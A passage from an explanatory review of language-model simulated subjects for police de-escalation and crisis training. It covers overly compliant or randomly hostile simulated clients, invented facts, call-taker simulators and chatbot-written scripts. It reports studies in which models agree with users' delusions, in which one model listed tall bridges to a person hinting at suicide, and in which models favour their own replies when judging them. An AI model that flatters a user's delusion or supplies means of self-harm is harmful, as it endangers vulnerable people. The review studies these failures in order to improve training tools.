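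The sample is also tiny, with 24 replies from three conversations. If the replies were independent, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of positive replies would run from about 55 to 88 per cent. The real uncertainty is larger because each reply depends on the ones before it. The researchers recorded no case in which a "failure" phrase led to a clear reply, so the pilot gives no evidence of how this subject responds to a dismissive officer.

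To test whether a simulated subject responds to an officer's tone, a developer could run the same persona 50 times against a short script of patient lines and 50 times against a script of dismissive ones. The test would not take any officers off duty. If the subject calms down about as often in both sets, the officer's tone has little effect on whether it calms down. High ratings from experienced officers would not have revealed that.

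### Simulated clients who resist too little

Researchers who build simulated clients for training counsellors have studied this problem for longer, and they repeatedly find that the clients are too cooperative. In *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025), students and professional counsellors practised on a system called SimPatient. They praised its realism but wanted more resistance and ambivalence, because the patients mostly came across as motivated people ready to change. Trainees can evidently find a character both realistic and too easy, so the high ratings in the Arlington pilot don't rule out a subject who is too cooperative.

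*When Clients Stop Following* (2026) describes many simulated therapy clients that resist a little at first but become compliant after only a few turns, giving "artificial signals of therapeutic progress". In police training, the equivalent would be a man on a bridge who steps back from the edge on the fourth exchange, whatever the officer said in the first three.

*Beyond Compliance* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often simulated clients reacted cooperatively to a simulated counsellor. The same counsellor talked to several kinds of client, using 50 client profiles. With Patient-Ψ, in which a model simply receives a profile and plays it, 87.9 per cent of the client's reactions were cooperative. The figure fell to 62.3 per cent for a version whose profile specified low receptivity, so prompting does make a client more difficult. But that client tended to keep resisting in the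 same way, and counsellors rated its realism only 2.01 out of 3, compared with 1.87 for Patient-Ψ.

Liu and colleagues then trained their own client, ResistClient, on counselling conversations that they had rewritten to include resistance. It cooperated about as often, 60.8 per cent of the time, and scored 2.39 for realism. They don't compare any of these rates with those of real clients, so we can't tell from them how often a simulated client should cooperate. The right rate would be different for police training anyway, because counselling clients have usually asked for help and drivers stopped by police haven't.

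Following an established theory of resistance in therapy, Liu and colleagues list five kinds: controlling, emotional, defensive, avoidant and compliant. Compliant resistance matters to anyone who designs police scenarios, because people sometimes agree in order to end a conversation. A man who says "I'm fine now, thank you, you can go" may be no safer than he was ten minutes earlier. A good simulated subject would sometimes do this, and a program that scores only wording would record it as a success.

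Liu and colleagues attribute the excess cooperation to alignment training. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) offers some support. In the study, 18 models played characters from novels, with 200 characters at each of four moral levels. An automated judge started each score at 5 and deducted points for anything out of character. Average scores were 3.21 for moral paragons, 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. Switching the prompt between first and third person made almost no difference, nor did letting the models reason before they answered.

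This evidence fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since Yi and colleagues did not compare the same model before and after alignment training. It also applies only partly to police work. Most people in crisis are nearer to "flawed but good" than to villains, and the models played "flawed but good" characters almost as well as paragons. They may have more trouble playing people who mislead or distrust the officer. "Deceitful", "suspicious" and "paranoid" were among the ten traits that models handled worst when playing villains, and a frightened man who is hiding a knife could be all three. The models tested date from 2025, so current ones may do better.

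### What training on real encounters changed

Small models are also too polite in police scenes, but training on real encounters makes them much less so. Hasan and colleagues give examples from Qwen 2.5, a small open model from Alibaba. When an officer shouted at the driver to step out of the vehicle, the untuned model replied, "I am afraid I cannot comply with that request." When an officer ordered the subject to stop resisting, it replied, "Please calm down", which is closer to what the officer should say. After fine-tuning on DeEscalWild, the same model answered the first order with "I ain't getting out!" and demanded to know the reason for the stop.

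Hasan and colleagues fine-tuned five small models and had an automated judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, score the realism of their replies from 0 to 100. Scores rose by 18.5 to 28.1 points. A second judge, GPT-5.4, gave similar gains of 17.9 to 27.2 points, so the improvement doesn't depend on a single judge. Qwen 2.5 scored highest after tuning, rising from 35.4 to 62.1. That is in the lower part of the middle band, 51 to 84, which the judge's instructions describe as "plausible but slightly stiff or predictable". Scores of 85 and above are reserved for replies that match real speech.

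Two human experts were more generous. One teaches de-escalation to police, and the other specialises in trauma and crisis intervention. They read conversations from 12 scenarios without knowing which model had written which, and rated each on 15 criteria:

| Model playing the civilian | Overall, out of 5 | Natural speech | Response to de-escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, untuned | 2.29 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
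| Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned | 4.28 | 4.50 | 4.20 |
| Llama 3.2, fine-tuned | 3.66 | 3.65 | 3.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 3.90 | 4.57 | 3.83 |

The gain from fine-tuning is large and almost certainly real. The fine-tuned model's lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much larger general-purpose model, is less convincing. Gemini had no training on the corpus, only a prompt with instructions to be "aggressive, short, and reactive" and eight sample exchanges in which the suspect was angry or defiant. But a quarter of the scenarios the experts read involved little or no tension, and a consistently hostile suspect doesn't fit those. A better prompt might have closed much of the 0.38-point gap.

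In the main test, the model's replies also have no effect on the conversation. At each turn, the model receives the real officer's next line from the recording, whatever it replied the turn before. If the model has the driver agree to get out, the recorded officer may order him out again, because the real driver refused. The test can therefore show whether replies sound like those of a person under stress, but it is poorly suited to showing whether the subject gives in too early. The recorded lines also contain hints about how the real civilian was behaving, such as "Stop resisting!", and the model can follow these hints.

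Axon has compared its characters' replies with what the real person said in the original transcript and found no statistically significant difference in its measures. This is encouraging for single replies, but a simulated subject can give 50 appropriate replies and still calm down ten turns too early, and an average over replies would barely show the problem.

### A score that rewards giving in

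Hasan and colleagues also ran conversations that could develop freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro played the officer, each of the small models took a turn as the civilian, and an automated judge gave every conversation a "de-escalation rate". Despite its name, this is not the share of conversations that calm down. It is a score from 0 to 100 for how the conversation ends:

- **0 to 25:** the subject ends up more agitated, or the scene ends in force.
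- **26 to 50:** the crisis has paused, but nothing has been resolved.
- **51 to 75:** the subject is measurably calmer and can talk rationally.
- **76 to 100:** the subject is also willing to agree to a way forward and trusts the officer.

The judge subtracts 15 points if the officer keeps repeating the same lines and 20 if the officer's dialogue is unrealistic. It does not deduct points when the subject gives in too easily.

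This score would be a reasonable way to grade an officer, but here the same model plays the officer every time. Differences in the score therefore come mainly from the civilian, and a civilian who gives in quickly will score higher. Hasan and colleagues present Qwen 2.5's rise from 56.8 to 76.8 after fine-tuning as an improvement. Taken alone, it could equally mean that the fine-tuned civilian is easier to calm than it should be.

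That reading is less likely because the realism scores for the same conversations rose from 61.3 to 75.2, and the team's realism rubric deducts up to 30 points for unexplained sudden compliance. Stiffness may also have lowered the untuned model's score. A subject who keeps saying he cannot comply stops the conversation from progressing, and could lead the officer into repetition, which carries a 15-point deduction.

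Still, an average in the top band looks optimistic compared with the recordings. When annotators sorted 100 of the real videos, they classified 12 as successful de-escalation and 10 as failed attempts. The simulated officer may be better than the real ones, since its prompt told it to use standard de-escalation strategies throughout. Researchers could check by scoring the recorded encounters with the same rubric. A realistic simulated subject facing an officer of ordinary skill should produce scores close to those of the recordings, and higher scores would suggest that the subject calms down too easily.

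### Hostility with no cause in the conversation

Liu and colleagues ran another test that shows how the same model can be too soft and too hostile. They gave each model the counsellor's lines from existing sessions and compared its reactions with those of a reference client. The results use two standard measures:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{resistance at the right moments}}{\text{all resistance the model produced}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{resistance at the right moments}}{\text{all resistance in the reference}}$$

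Low precision means the simulated client often objects without reason, and low recall means it often fails to object when provoked. Qwen3-8B, a small model with no special training, had a precision of 37 per cent and a recall of 49 per cent, so most of its resistance was unwarranted and it missed about half of the moments that called for resistance. GPT-5.1, a far larger model, scored 59 per cent on precision and 63 per cent on recall. ResistClient, which is Qwen3-8B after fine-tuning and further training on experts' feedback, scored 70 and 79 per cent.

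ResistClient had an advantage because it was trained on the same rewritten dataset that the reference clients came from. But that doesn't explain why the untrained model timed its resistance poorly. The untrained model resisted more often than ResistClient, so a designer who looked only at the amount of resistance might have thought it was the tougher and better practice partner.

Some methods for making a simulated client more difficult also make it hostile without cause. AnnaAgent, another system in the comparison, adds a random emotion to the client's instructions at every turn. Its cooperation rate was 78.6 per cent, well below Patient-Ψ's, but its realism score was only 0.08 points higher. Random anger makes practice harder without teaching anything, because the counsellor could not have prevented it.

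Alignment training may contribute to crude hostility as well as to excessive politeness. Yi and colleagues describe a scene in which two scheming characters should be probing each other for weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.1 turned it into a shouting match with insults and physical threats, while GLM-4.6, which ranked highest at playing villains, kept it a battle of wits. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises deceit more heavily than open aggression. If they are right, a developer who asks for a guarded, evasive subject may get an openly aggressive one.

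Training data can also teach hostility. DeEscalWild comes from channels with names like "COPSCAM - Criminal Chase" and "Police Bodycam Arrests HQ", whose owners have every reason to post dramatic encounters. Suppose that one stop in 50 turns hostile, and that a channel is 50 times as likely to post a hostile stop as a quiet one. The odds of hostility among the posted videos are then

$$\frac{1}{49} \times 50 = \frac{50}{49}$$

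so just over half of them are hostile. A model that learns from those videos will learn that asking for a driving licence starts an argument about half the time.

Those numbers are invented, and the annotators found plenty of quiet material in the real corpus. A persona that describes a calm driver should also offset some of the skew. But Hasan and colleagues chose tense encounters because de-escalation matters most there. That makes the encounters good practice scenarios but poor examples for teaching a model how people answer an ordinary question.

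Transcripts also leave out nonverbal causes. A man may shout because an officer has grabbed his arm, put a hand on a holster or stepped too close, but the transcript will show only a polite sentence followed by a shout. In one example from the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, the subject yells, "Why are you grabbing me?" That makes sense in a struggle, but it would make no sense in a headset session where the officer has touched nobody.

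One response is to let the software observe more than words. *From Multimodal Signals to Adaptive XR Experiences for De-escalation Training* (Nierula, Tomotaki-Dawoud et al., 2026) describes a virtual-reality system for police under development at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute in Berlin. It analyses the officer's words, voice, gestures and distance from the subject. To learn which gestures matter, the team asked 600 German residents to rate how each of 19 gestures could escalate or calm an encounter in ten scenarios. Those ratings will set how the subject reacts, which seems much better than a designer's guess.

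More sensors also mean more chances to misread the officer. In German, addressing a stranger with the informal "du" instead of "Sie" can sound disrespectful, so the system checks for it. In a pilot with 20 officers, its judgement of formality was right only 68 per cent of the time. If the simulated subject acted on every such reading, it would sometimes take offence at a polite officer, who could not tell why. Nierula and colleagues warn that overconfident readings can indicate aggression "where none exists". For now, their system passes its readings to a human instead of changing the subject's behaviour automatically. The reactions they plan for the subject are also small, such as stepping back and glancing away, and the subject must then wait several seconds before reacting again.

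ResistClient instead makes the model work out a reason before it chooses the client's reaction. The model first considers what in the client's history might make the client resist, then what the counsellor has just said. In a police scenario, a man whose brother died in custody might bristle when an officer mentions a cell, while another man would hardly notice. The extra text takes time to generate, which is awkward in a spoken exchange, but an instructor could check it afterwards and easily spot a subject that became furious for no stated reason.

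Axon says its characters' mood changes "aren't always predictable" and can catch officers off guard. The same is true of real people, and some surprise is useful in training. But the surprise needs a cause that the officer could have discovered, or could at least understand when an instructor explains it later.

### What an officer's first 45 words can reveal

The best-known evidence on how an officer's words relate to escalation comes from traffic stops. *Escalated police stops of Black men are linguistically and psychologically distinct* (Rho, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) analysed body-camera recordings of Black drivers in one mid-sized American city. The recordings covered nearly 600 stops in a single month, according to Stanford GSB, one of the researchers' business school. The researchers counted a stop as escalated if police searched, handcuffed or arrested the driver, which happened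 to about 15 per cent of the Black drivers stopped that month.

In stops that escalated, the officer's first 45 words tended to contain abrupt orders and no explanation (NPR Illinois, 2023). Escalation was less likely when the officer began by giving a reason for the stop.

Axon cites this study to support its statement that an officer's first 45 words "can determine" whether a situation escalates. In an interview published by WYSU (2023), Rho described the finding more carefully, saying the words "can be quite telling about how the stop will end". The words could predict escalation without causing it, in which case changing them would not prevent it.

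An example with invented numbers shows how the words could predict the outcome without affecting it. Suppose that one driver in ten has an outstanding arrest warrant, and that the officer learns this from the number plate before walking up to the car. With those drivers, officers open with an order 80 per cent of the time and escalate 90 per cent of the time, whatever their first words. With everyone else, they open with an order 10 per cent of the time and escalate 5 per cent of the time, again whatever they say first. Then

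$$P(\text{escalation} \mid \text{order}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.05}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.45$$

while the same calculation for stops that open without an order gives 0.07. Orders look more than six times as dangerous, although in this example they change nothing.

Another reason for caution is that officers decide whether to search, handcuff or arrest someone, so an opening order may be the first step of a search the officer already had in mind. The 45 words also take almost 30 seconds on average, which is long enough for the driver to answer and the officer to react. And the study provides little evidence about how a driver's own mood develops, which a simulated subject has to reproduce.

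WNYC's *For Black drivers, a police officer's first 45 words are a portent* describes a study in which researchers played Black men recordings of officers' opening words to drivers and asked what they expected to happen. When the officer began with an order and no reason, the men predicted escalation in over 84 per cent of cases. They worried about the use of force 80 per cent of the time, although none of the stops in the study had involved any. The listeners were not the drivers, and the recordings may have differed in tone as well as in wording. Even so, this is decent evidence that an unexplained order frightens people, and a designer could reasonably have such an order trigger escalation in a simulated driver.

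The officer's opening should not, however, determine how the scene ends. If it did, an officer could not recover from a bad start and could be careless after a good one. Axon's motel guest seems to avoid this problem, since the company says that a tense character can gradually calm down if the officer is patient. A developer can check this with one more script, in which the officer begins with a bare order, then apologises and explains. The subject should end up calmer than if the officer had kept giving orders, but should take longer to calm down than if the officer had explained the reason at the start.

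## Invented facts and unsafe advice in generated dialogue and scripts

A simulated subject can spoil an exercise by stating a fact that isn't in the scenario, even if it otherwise reacts sensibly to the officer. Trainers also ask chatbots to write scenarios or lines for the officer, and those lines can be illegal, against department policy or wrong for the subject's condition.

### How a suicidal man acquires a gun

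Suppose a trainer writes a scenario sheet about Mark, who is 46 and sitting at his kitchen table. His wife has called the police because he told her he wanted to die. He lost his job in March, and he has a bottle of pills in front of him, which he will hand over once somebody lets him talk about the job for a few minutes. The sheet doesn't mention firearms because the trainer didn't picture a gun in the scene.

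A few minutes in, the officer asks Mark whether there is a gun in the house. It is a good question, and the model has to answer it, but nothing in the prompt settles the answer. The reply will depend on what people in similar texts tend to say, and plenty of suicidal men in American news and fiction have a gun. If the model says yes 30 per cent of the time, the chance that ten officers in a row all get the same answer is

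$$0.7^{10} + 0.3^{10} \approx 0.03$$

so the class will almost certainly have practised two different scenarios while the trainer believes it practised one.

Say the model answers, "My dad's revolver. It's in the drawer." Most of what the officer should do next changes:

| | Sheet as written | After the line about the revolver |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Near enough to talk quietly | Farther back, behind cover, with Mark's hands in view |
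| Next question | Whether he has taken any pills | Exactly where the gun is |
| Mark's wife | Can wait in the next room | Leaves the house |
| If Mark opens a drawer | Probably harmless | Possibly a deadly threat |

The debrief then goes wrong too, because the instructor's checklist comes from the sheet and gives credit for moving closer and getting the pills. An officer who backed away and called for help loses marks for a correct response. Worse, an officer who missed the remark and walked up to the table gets full marks for approaching an armed man. An instructor who heard the remark can grade against the right-hand column instead.

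A model can also deny a fact that is on the sheet. *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?* (2026), which tested ChatGPT as a patient for medical training, gives the example of a patient whose mother had a heart attack at 56 but who tells the doctor there is no heart trouble in the family. In police training this error is harder to detect, because real people lie about weapons. If the sheet gives Mark a knife and he says he has nothing on him, the instructor can't tell a realistic lie from a software error unless the sheet also specifies when he lies.

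*DIPSY* (2026), which uses simulated psychiatric patients to test diagnostic interviews, addresses this with a rule that the patient may minimise or hold back a fact but never contradict it. Under the same prompt, the patient may not add symptoms, medications, dates or events, or name its own disorder. It also must not confirm a specific detail just because the doctor has named it, and should talk about what is on its sheet instead. That last rule suits a psychiatric interview better than the scene in Mark's kitchen, because a man who changes the subject when an officer asks about a gun sounds as if he has one. It is safer for the sheet to include answers to the questions any competent officer will ask, about weapons, pills, other people in the house and earlier attempts.

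Once the model has invented the revolver, its later replies have to stay consistent with it. Hasan and colleagues list this kind of consistency as a requirement for simulated civilians, who should recall their own identity and the concerns they have raised. The recorded encounters in their benchmark run to about 190 turns. The revolver exists only in the transcript, so if the software trims the old turns that mention it to keep the prompt short, the model no longer has any record of it.

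A model with alignment training may also stop playing Mark and recommend a crisis line to the officer, or a safety filter may block the reply. In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) found that one model returned nothing in 7.5 per cent of crisis conversations. The rate was 34.2 per cent in conversations with a pattern of escalation and 0.8 per cent in those about planning a suicide. The model in that test was answering a person in distress, not playing one. But if a filter behaved the same way in a simulation, the subject would fall silent just as he began to shout, and the officer might mistake the silence for successful de-escalation.

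### How often simulated patients invent facts

The best count of invented facts comes from health care. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (2026), an automated judge checked 8,210 medical facts stated by simulated patients and labelled 96.6 per cent accurate, 1.1 per cent inaccurate and 2.3 per cent unsupported by the patient's profile. The judge agreed only moderately with human annotators about which facts were unsupported, so the 2.3 per cent figure is rough.

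As with breaks in persona, a low rate adds up over a session. At 2.3 per cent, a simulated subject who states 30 facts would invent at least one about half the time. Most inventions would be harmless, but police scenario sheets are probably less detailed than medical profiles, so the model would have more to make up.

*MentalHospital* (2026) uses a sharper test, which checks whether simulated psychiatric patients accept false premises in the questions they are asked. A police trainer could copy it by asking Mark, "You told the dispatcher you had a knife. Where is it now?" Officers ask such questions by accident when they misremember a call, and a simulated subject who accepts the premise would make the officer's mistake true in the scenario.

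### What Nashville's call simulator checks

The most complete set of safeguards belongs to a simulator for emergency call-takers, which Chen, Chason and colleagues (2024), in *Sim911*, built with Nashville's emergency communications department. The model plays the caller, and a trainee asks the questions. Chen and colleagues had found that a plain model made up places, which is a serious fault when the trainee's first job is to establish where to send help. Their system works in three stages:

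1. **Before training.** The team tagged 11,841 archived calls by type of incident and type of caller. It also assembled a list of real local addresses, a map of how places connect, and the department's question protocols.
2. **At the start of a call.** The software retrieves past calls with the same tags as the exercise and adds them to the prompt, along with a step-by-step explanation of the task and samples of how similar callers spoke.
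3. **Before each reply.** One program checks the format. A second works out what kind of incident the reply describes and rejects it if that differs from the assignment. A third picks out any address and rejects the reply if the address doesn't exist. The trainee or trainer can also reject a reply by hand.

To measure the effect of each part, the team recreated calls from the tags of 2,641 real ones, using scripted questions in place of a trainee:

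| Version | Locations that Google Maps could find | Match with the assigned incident |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 99.19% | 98.42% |
| Without the output checks | 89.11% | 89.48% |
| Without retrieval | 61.47% | 96.44% |
| GPT-4o alone | 61.01% | 81.63% |

Retrieval accounts for most of the gain on locations, since without it the system does hardly better than GPT-4o alone. The scores in the second column are less convincing because Chen and colleagues took them from the system's own checking program. The system already uses that program to reject replies that describe the wrong incident, so its remaining replies will naturally score well.

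The checks also take time. When the software had one attempt at a reply, it caught 53.13 per cent of the bad replies. With up to three attempts it caught 98.47 per cent, but the average delay rose from 24 to 61 milliseconds per token, or from about 0.7 to 1.8 seconds for a 30-token reply. If all three attempts fail, the software returns the best reply it has, so a bad line can still reach the trainee.

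A larger gap is that the factual check only verifies that an address exists. In a sample call about an abandoned car, the trainee wrongly says the caller described it as red. The caller replies that it never mentioned a colour and that the car is grey, which is how a simulated caller should handle a false premise. Asked for identifying marks, it then adds a dent in the passenger door and a bumper sticker for a local radio station. The system receives only the type of incident and leaves such details to the model, and the evaluation deliberately excluded them. That is reasonable for an abandoned car, but the same design would let the model invent a revolver for Mark, and none of the automated checks would flag it as long as the address was real.

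In another sample call, the trainee can't find the simulated caller's address and asks for a different one. The caller apologises and gives one. The published transcript hides both addresses, so the second may only correct the first. But if the model invented a new location to satisfy the request, the trainee has learned a dangerous way to handle a failed search.

Chen and colleagues write that their simulation for training call-takers "sometimes generates inaccurate or fabricated information". It covers 57 types of incident, against 40 in the department's initial training, and nine of the ten people who answered a survey considered it at least as good as training led by people. However, six of the ten were training officers and only two were trainees, and a survey of this kind measures how plausible the calls seem.

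### Training a model on real reports

Another approach is to change the model. Li, Liu and Huang (2025), in *VicSim*, fine-tuned a small version of Meta's Llama 2 on text messages that people at American colleges had sent to campus safety dispatchers. They wanted the simulated victim to stick to the facts, and to show emotion and write as real people do.

To handle facts, the software lists key details from a summary of the incident, such as names, times and places, in the prompt. To handle emotion and style, the team used adversarial training, which trains a second model to distinguish generated messages from real ones and the first to produce messages that the second classifies as real. The team had already trained the second model to detect emotions and grammatical errors.

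VicSim's results on factual accuracy are mixed. Its replies included 22.69 per cent of the key details in the summaries, compared with 13.12 per cent for GPT-4 and 31.26 per cent for the real people. Listing the details accounted for about three points of VicSim's score. But only 36.74 per cent of the details in VicSim's replies matched the summary, slightly less than without the list (37.42) and less than for GPT-4 (40.24). Li and colleagues conclude that the list reduces hallucination, but their figures show only that the model gives more of the right facts, not that it invents fewer wrong ones.

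Even the real people, who were describing what they had seen, scored 39.39 per cent on that second measure. Their true details often weren't in the summary, so a low score doesn't by itself prove that details were invented.

In one VicSim example, the summary records that a person described two stray dogs, "including their colors and breeds", but omits those details. When the dispatcher asks, VicSim describes two black and brown dogs, apparently a mix of German Shepherd and Labrador. The real person had reported one black and white dog and one brown one that looked like a pit bull mix. A police scenario sheet can cause the same problem. If it includes only "He has a history with the police", the model could invent anything from a parking dispute to an assault on an officer.

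Invented details also tend to come with negative emotion. Among VicSim's replies that matched the summary poorly, 68.23 per cent expressed negative feelings, compared with 21.70 per cent of such replies from real people. In one case VicSim added that a noisy group had been there for an hour and might "turn into something worse", while the real person wrote that the group seemed to have settled down. If a police simulator behaves the same way, the made-up details will often be alarming ones that an officer would be right to act on.

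Human raters are unlikely to catch invented details. When asked what someone was carrying, a real witness guessed it was a pipe, "maybe a hookah". VicSim described a small silver tube with a blue light on the front and said it was "pretty sure" this was a crack pipe. Raters recruited online judged VicSim's answer the more human of the two because it was more detailed, and a model can easily invent detail.

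VicSim's gains in style may not carry over to speech. Fewer than 6 per cent of real messages were free of grammatical errors, compared with over 55 per cent of VicSim's and over 88 per cent of those from models without adversarial training. The most common error in real messages was a missing full stop, which VicSim learned to imitate but which is inaudible in speech. The team tested only written reports, and no dispatchers took part.

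### What retrieval cannot prevent

*MentalHospital* likewise found that retrieving selected parts of a patient's record reduced hallucination. Retrieval doesn't help when there is nothing to retrieve, as with Mark's gun. It can also introduce errors if the material comes from other cases. A system that adds past calls about suicidal men to the prompt to make Mark sound realistic may also give him a weapon from one of those calls.

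Retrieval doesn't control when the model uses a fact, either. One VicSim summary covered a whole conversation, including the caller's frustration when no officer had come after 20 minutes. The simulated caller complained about that wait before it had happened, immediately after the dispatcher promised to tell the officers. The real caller had replied "Excellent, thank you" at that point. A trainer can reduce this risk by splitting the summary into what the subject knows at the start and what comes out later, and by having the software release the second part only when the officer has done what is needed to draw it out.

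The software could keep a running list of the facts the model invents, show it to the instructor and add it to every later prompt. This wouldn't stop the model from inventing facts in the first place, but it would keep Mark's story consistent and give the debrief an accurate record of the scene the officer faced.

### Scenarios and lines written by a chatbot

Trainers have used general chatbots for this work for several years. Anand and Polyak (2024), in *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models for Enhanced Virtual Non-Player Character Interactions*, tested ChatGPT on police protocols for verbal de-escalation and reported successes and shortcomings with basic techniques. The thesis behind that paper, Anand's *Exploring the applications and limitations of large language models* (2023), also reports that a simple scenario with two characters worked better than moderate and complex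 ones. The study was qualitative and the models have changed a great deal since, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

Published advice to trainers is brief. Police1's *How to use AI to create police officer training* recommends telling the chatbot to act as an experienced shift commander and write a five-minute briefing, a scenario for discussion and a quiz. It also recommends that trainers treat the chatbot as an intern, verify what it produces, and check the result against department policy and the law.

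In the Police1 article's sample output, ChatGPT wrote a quiz question about a driver who is nervous and speaks inconsistently but shows no obvious physical signs of impairment. The answer key lists conducting a field sobriety test as the correct response. Another option, asking open-ended questions and observing the responses, fits the facts better, and ChatGPT had recommended it in the briefing a few paragraphs earlier. Police1 leaves readers to judge the quality of the output, so the editors may have knowingly left the mistake in. A trainer who used the quiz unchanged would mark officers wrong for choosing to ask questions.

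Legal mistakes are easy to miss because they can sound authoritative. States differ on when police may take someone to a hospital against their will, and if the prompt doesn't name the state, a chatbot may write "You have to come with us" for an officer who has no legal authority to force the person to go. A line can also be lawful but break department policy, for instance by sending an officer alone into a room where policy requires two.

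Other lines are unsuitable for the person hearing them. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) notes that agreeing with a delusion contradicts the training materials of professionals who work with psychosis. An officer who says "I believe you, they're watching the house" may sound kind, but is telling a frightened man that he is in danger. The officer can say that it must be frightening without confirming the belief. A script for talking with a suicidal person can fail by offering warm reassurance without ever asking directly about suicide.

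A trainer who asks for a scenario based on a real incident may also get invented quotations, much as speech recognisers insert words into silence. To protect privacy, the VicSim team masked names and places in real messages and had a language model fill the gaps. One complaint now reads that a neighbour "has been singing since NATO", and the dispatcher answers on behalf of Interpol. These errors are easy to notice because they are absurd. A plausible invented quotation attributed to a real officer, or to a man the police killed, would be much harder to spot and could be cruel to his family.

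### How models answer suicidal and delusional statements

No one seems to have published a count of these errors in police training scripts. The closest evidence comes from tests in which a model replies directly to a person in crisis. These tests at least show what a model produces when it is supposed to give a good reply.

In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) wrote two statements for each of five symptoms, gave them to language models, and judged the replies against clinical guidelines. In one statement, a person who has just lost their job asks about tall bridges. GPT-4o expressed sympathy and then named some. In another, a person can't understand why everyone treats them normally when they know they are dead. Every model invited the person to say more without telling them they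 were alive.

The better models replied appropriately to suicidal statements about 80 per cent of the time. For delusions, the figure was about 45 per cent for GPT-4o and the largest Llama 3.1, even with a prompt that summarised good practice. Sixteen human therapists replied appropriately 93 per cent of the time across all the statements. There were only ten statements, so the percentages for single symptoms depend heavily on the wording of two sentences. The replies were also judged by a therapist's standard, and an officer at the door might do better to ask the man whether he is hurt than to discuss whether he is dead.

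Newer models do better on delusions, though not uniformly. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed real conversations from 18 people who had suffered delusions and psychological harm while using chatbots, and had each model write the next reply. GPT-4o showed delusional behaviour, such as endorsing the belief, in about 50 per cent of replies, and GPT-5.4 in 15.6 per cent. Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 64.1 per cent, did worse than a smaller model in its own family. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate of failing to discourage self-harm from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. Police1 advises trainers to keep working in the same chat thread. The effect may not carry over to a trainer's thread, which contains very different material, but trainers can easily start a new one as a precaution.

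On suicide and other crises, recent results vary with what the researchers count:

- *Beyond Simulations* (2026) found potentially harmful content in 18.0 to 52.0 per cent of replies from six general models to prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drug use. A system built for mental health, Ash, produced it in 6.2 per cent.
- *K-Bench* (2026) is more encouraging. Its leading models scored above 95 for handling risk, while weaker set-ups varied widely in how well they explored it.
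- *DistressBench* tested 25 models on 718 conversations that clinicians had written. The median model avoided harmful suggestions 94.5 per cent of the time, but met only 46.0 per cent of the criteria for "de-escalation", which here means practical steps to reduce distress. The best model reached 74.6 per cent.

The *DistressBench* result matters most for scripts because it suggests that current chatbots are more likely to omit something necessary than to write something shocking. Even when models fully recognised the crisis, they missed at least one of the clinicians' recommended sources of help 35.3 per cent of the time, though most of those replies still offered some route to human help. A trainer looking for offensive lines would approve such a script, and the officer would learn to sound caring without finding out what the person needs.

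These scores probably overstate how well the models would write for police. Rein and colleagues found that longer replies scored higher, and the median model's typical reply was 320 words. That takes about two minutes to say aloud, which is far too long for an officer talking to a man on a ledge. A trainer would have to ask for much shorter replies, and the model might cut the practical steps first.

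Asking the chatbot whether its own script is good enough is unlikely to help. When Rein and colleagues showed models a reply that met a criterion their own replies had failed, the models usually preferred their own. When the models were told the criterion, they could usually pick out the reply that met it. A trainer will therefore get a more useful check by asking whether the officer's lines include a direct question about suicide.

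## How simulated subjects portray mental illness, disability and race

If a persona reads only "man with schizophrenia", the model has to invent almost everything else about him. It will draw on whatever usually accompanies that diagnosis in its training text, which includes crime reports and thrillers. Officers may then practise on a stereotype, and they may meet the same one repeatedly, because the model tends to invent similar details each time.

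### One patient, many times over

The best measurements of these portrayals are for depression. *The Average Patient* (2026) had 17 models answer psychiatric questionnaires in character, then compared their answers with those of real people who had the same total score. One questionnaire, the PHQ-9, rates nine symptoms of depression from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). Two people can both score 15 with different problems. For example, one may struggle more with poor sleep and loss of interest, and the other with feelings of worthlessness and trouble concentrating.

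At total scores of 15 to 24, the simulated patients reported all of the first eight symptoms in at least 99 per cent of cases, compared with 47 to 62 per cent for real respondents. Two real people also differed from each other 3.0 to 8.6 times as much as two patients played by the same model.

*The Average Patient* proposes that a model given only a diagnosis and a severity answers each question at the level typical of that label. An inequality from information theory shows why the characters then come out alike. If $\Pi$ is the persona and $\hat{X}$ is the character's set of answers, with $\hat{X}_k$ the answer to question $k$, then

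$$H(\hat{X}) \le I(\Pi;\hat{X}) + \sum_k H(\hat{X}_k \mid \Pi)$$

Here $H$ measures variety in bits. The first term on the right is the information that passes from the persona into the answers, and the second is the randomness left in each answer once the persona is fixed. A persona that names one of four severities carries at most two bits, enough to tell four characters apart. Randomness adds little, because at the models' average level it allows the equivalent of only 6 to 97 different completed forms, compared with about 1,300 to 12,500 for real respondents with the same totals. A department that runs 50 sessions with "a severely depressed man" will therefore get much the same character in each session.

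The simulated subject will probably also be more ill than the trainer asked for. Models told that they were mildly depressed had a median depression score of 12, although the mild range ends at 9. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) found the same tendency when six models played five patients from published case reports. Every model came within about half a point of the most severe patient's real score, which was 5.25 out of 6. The mildest patient had scored 2.64, but the models' scores for her ranged from 4.08 to 5.37. Haase and colleagues call this a "missing middle". In police work, it would include a man who hears voices but can talk about them sensibly while he waits for a lift to hospital.

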